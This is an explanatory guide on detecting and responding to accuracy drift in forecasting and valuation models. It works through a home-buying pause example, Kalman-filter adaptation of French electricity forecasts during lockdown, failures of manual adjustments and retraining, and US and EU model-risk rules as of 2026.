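Suppose a company buys 100 homes a week, resells them for an average of $400,000 and normally makes $4,000 on each. An alarm suggests that all its valuations are 4% too high. If so, it is overpaying by $16,000 per home and would lose $12,000 on each, or $1.2 million on a week's purchases.

If the company pauses for a week, it earns nothing on new purchases and still pays $200,000 for idle staff and contractors.

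| Choice for the week | Result if the overestimate is real | Result if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −$1,200,000 | +$400,000 |
| Buy half as many homes | −$600,000 | +$200,000 |
| Pause | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |

On average, the best choice is to continue if the chance that the overestimate is real is below 25%, to buy half as many if it is between 25% and 50%, and to pause if it is above 50%.

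A standard cumulative-sum chart that receives one error a day gives a false alarm about every 465 days. If a real shift happens about once every 1,000 days, there are about two false alarms for each real one, so a new alarm has a 32% chance of being real. At that chance, the company would lose about $55,000 on average by halving purchases, compared with $110,000 by continuing and $200,000 by pausing. It should start by capping purchases at half and pause only if further evidence supports the alarm.

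Whether to pause also depends on the size of the error. If the overestimate were only 1%, the company would break even on the homes, and pausing would cost more than it saved. During a cap or a pause, the model should keep making predictions that nobody acts on, so that the company can compare them with later outcomes.

### Confirming the signal

The errors that set off an alarm are poor evidence for confirming it, because the monitor selected them for being unusually high. The company needs to check the alarm against new errors, which it can measure each day as it sells homes it already owns.

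Suppose the suspected shift is one standard deviation of the daily error. In those units, the average of seven new, independent daily errors has a standard deviation of 0.38. If the company treats the alarm as real when this average is above 0.5, it will be wrong about 9% of the time, whether or not there has been a shift. An average above 0.5 means the alarm has an 82% chance of being real, which justifies a pause. Otherwise the chance drops to about 5%, and the company can return to normal. If each error helps predict the next, the check needs more days.

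The analyst should also find out whether the recorded outcomes are final and whether a known, temporary event explains the errors. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that continually corrects forecasts of French electricity demand. The method skips public holidays and the days between a holiday and a weekend, because errors on those days are a poor guide to errors on normal days.

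### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Stored inputs differ from the original documents, and correcting them restores the old pattern of predictions | Fix the input and rerun the affected cases |
| Changed case mix | Errors within each group of similar cases are the same as before, but the groups' shares have changed | Correct the errors group by group |
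| Changed relation to outcomes | The inputs are right, but errors have shifted within groups of similar cases | Correct the average error for now, then retrain |
| Changed human adjustment | The model's own predictions are as accurate as before, but the figures people act on are not | Remove or recalculate the adjustment |

Inputs and human adjustments are worth checking first. Neither check needs outcomes, so both may take only hours. A broken input can also put cases in the wrong group.

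The mix of cases and the relation between inputs and outcomes often change together. Suppose 80% of the homes a company values are houses, with an average error of 0%, and 20% are flats, with an average error of +5%. The overall average error is +1%. Later, half the homes are flats, and the average error has risen to +2% for houses and +8% for flats, so the overall average is +5%. With the new mix and the old errors, it would have been +2.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 4 additional percentage points, and larger errors within each group account for the other 2.5.

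### Comparing the responses

| Response | When it is right | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A large error is likely and decisions are hard to reverse | Stops good decisions as well as bad ones |
| Cap the volume | The alarm is plausible but unconfirmed | Losses continue at a lower rate |
| Raise the margin for error | The company knows the direction and rough size of the error | Too small a margin still leaves losses |
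| Send cases to people | Reviewers have information that the model lacks | People can review only a few cases |
| Fall back on a simple model | The fault is in the main model or in an input that the simple model doesn't use | Usually less accurate in normal conditions |
| Correct the average error | The error is similar for all kinds of cases | Becomes a new error when conditions change again |
| Retrain | The relation to outcomes has changed and there are enough new outcomes | Slow, and old data can dominate |

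In the home-buying example, raising the margin for error means making lower offers. If the overestimate is 4%, cutting every offer by 4% of the home's value restores the usual profit, as long as owners accept as often as before. If the overestimate is 8%, the company still loses $1.2 million a week after the cut. If the alarm was false, most owners will probably refuse the lower offers.

A company can also adjust the margin automatically. Suppose a shop wants enough milk on 95% of days. It raises its stock level by 19 crates each day it runs out, and lowers it by one crate on each day that it doesn't run out. The level settles where the shop runs out on about one day in 20, because the increases and decreases then balance (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). Larger steps respond faster to a change but make the level less steady. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) uses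 a more elaborate version of this method to update the range around each forecast, and combines several step sizes so that nobody has to choose one.

Human review works best for the cases with the most money at stake. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 decisions a week would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers, while reviewing only the largest 5% would occupy about one. Reviewers also need recent information, or they may share the model's outdated assumptions.

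A simple fallback model needs testing before anyone relies on it. During France's first lockdown, for example, an obvious fallback for forecasting electricity demand was to treat every day as a Saturday, but on its own this was less accurate than the standard model.

### How forecasters adapted in France

The French study by Obst and colleagues tested better ways to adapt a forecasting model to lockdown. In the first weeks, the standard model's forecasts were so inaccurate that experts had to correct them. The researchers advised against training a model from scratch because there were too few days of lockdown data.

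One of their methods kept the shapes of the old model's curves, such as the effect of temperature, and adjusted only ten multipliers. They updated these with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for revising estimates as new data arrive. In a simplified version with only one number to adjust, the level of demand, the update is

new level = old level + [P / (P + σ²)] × (outcome − prediction)

where P measures how uncertain the current level is and σ² is the variance of ordinary daily noise. After years of stable data, P is small. If P is 0.05σ², each day's update corrects only about 5% of the error.

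At the start of the lockdown, the researchers greatly increased P, so the filter responded much faster. In the simplified version, adding σ² to P raises the first day's correction to 51%. If demand fell by 10% and stayed there, then after seven days, ignoring noise, the unchanged filter's error would still be 7.4% of the old demand, compared with 1.2% for the one with the larger P. P shrinks again as data accumulate, so the filter becomes steadier.

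Loosening the filter requires a date for the change, and an alarm can give an approximate one. The researchers already knew when the lockdown had started, and they set the break a day before the official start because people's behaviour had changed by then.

Another method, fine-tuning, started from the old model's coefficients and moved them towards the new data in 50 to 100 small steps. The researchers also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to adjust the French forecasts from the first day.

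The best weighted average of the forecasts had an error of 2.54% in the first month, removing about two thirds of the increase in the standard model's error. The tests used past data, with actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been larger.

Researchers returned to these methods when an energy crisis changed French electricity demand in 2022. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) compares three versions of the filter and explains that the one that doesn't allow for drift adapts little. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) reports that, for the same crisis, this version took 1.7 seconds to compute, while tuning one that allows for drift took 48 minutes. A different model, retrained repeatedly on recent data, took 114 seconds to tune and 52 seconds to train. Computing time was therefore a smaller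 obstacle to adapting quickly than the scarcity of data from the new conditions.

### How corrections fail

A fixed adjustment can remain in place after the condition it was made for has passed, as Zillow's alleged overlays may have done. Suppose a company's forecasts are 4% too high, so a manager subtracts 4 percentage points. If the model's own error then gradually disappears, the adjustment will make the forecasts too low.

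| Week | Model's error | Adjustment | Error of the figure the company uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | −4% | 0% |
| 4 | +3% | −4% | −1% |
| 6 | +1% | −4% | −3% |
| 8 | 0% | −4% | −4% |

The adjustment improves accuracy only while the model's error is more than half the adjustment's size, here 2%. By week 6 it makes the predictions less accurate. Someone who sees only the last column might conclude that the model has started to predict too low.

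Every manual adjustment should therefore have an expiry date and a record of the errors with and without it. If this adjustment expired after four weeks, the manager would see from the record that it was already a point too large and could renew it at 3 points or less. An adjustment should also expire whenever the company retrains the model, so that the company doesn't correct the same error twice. Corrections based on recent errors, like those that would have improved Google's flu estimates, shrink automatically when the errors do.

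Retraining can fail because the training data mixes old and new conditions. *Forecasting time series with constraints* used a rolling window of two years and two months. One month after a change, only about 4% of the data in such a window comes from the new conditions. If demand fell by 10% and a model learned only average demand, retraining after a month would lower its forecasts by about 0.4%. Models that also use the previous day's demand adapt faster. Some training periods contain several changes. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trained models on French data from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes ordinary years, the pandemic and the start of the energy crisis. It used a Kalman filter to adapt them.

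A company can give recent data more weight. Obst and colleagues tested weights that decline exponentially with the age of the data. If the weight falls by 5% a day, new conditions account for half the total weight after two weeks. But the estimates are then based on the equivalent of only about 40 days of data, so they are noisier. The researchers chose the rate by testing it on the last year of their training data, which ended before the pandemic. A stable year tends to favour a slow decline, which is the wrong choice after a sudden change.

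Retraining every model on the same recent data can also make their errors more alike. In the earlier example, ten models have individual errors with a standard deviation of 10 and a shared error with a standard deviation of 3.3. The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.1, and the average of all ten has a typical error of 4.6. If the company retrains them all on the same unusually warm month, and this adds an independent shared error with a standard deviation of 5, each model's typical error rises only from 10.5 to 11.7. But the correlation rises to 0.26, and the typical error of the average rises to 6.8. A company that tests each model separately would see errors increase by 11%, while the error of the combined forecast increased by almost 50%.

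To limit this, the company can retrain the models at different times or on data from different periods, and keep some older versions in the average. It should also remeasure the correlation between the models' errors before relying on the retrained group.

### Restoring in stages

The corrected model should first run without affecting decisions. A home-buying company can test it on homes that other people are selling, since those prices often become public. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 5%, about 40 independent sales give an 80% chance of detecting a remaining overestimate of 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The sales should be spread over several weeks, because sales in the same week are subject to the same market shocks.

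The company can then raise purchases in steps to, say, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of normal, meeting a preset condition before each step. It should restart its monitors with a new reference period that excludes the faulty weeks.

### What the rules require in December 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on banks' models since 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and recommends comparing a model's output with outcomes and monitoring its performance over time. If a model stops performing as expected, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it, or add an overlay. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

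The guidance recommends that a bank assess the combined risk of all its models, including their reliance on common assumptions, data or methods and anything else that could affect several of them at once. It does not give a way to measure this risk, such as error correlation, and does not cover errors shared between banks.

It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that addresses these systems and covers a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remedy failures. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also states that it does not imply a requirement to aggregate the risks of such systems.

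In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. One purpose of this monitoring is timely corrective action (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 155*). High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but normally not those that forecast a shop's demand.

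The duty has little practical effect yet. An amending law, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 72 was not postponed, but the article applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk. Most systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a voluntary template.

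The current text of the AI Act's *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires monitoring to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant. This could cover a model whose errors feed into another model. It does not mention errors that separate models share, so if two lenders' models never interact, they could make the same mistake and neither provider would have a clear duty to look for it.
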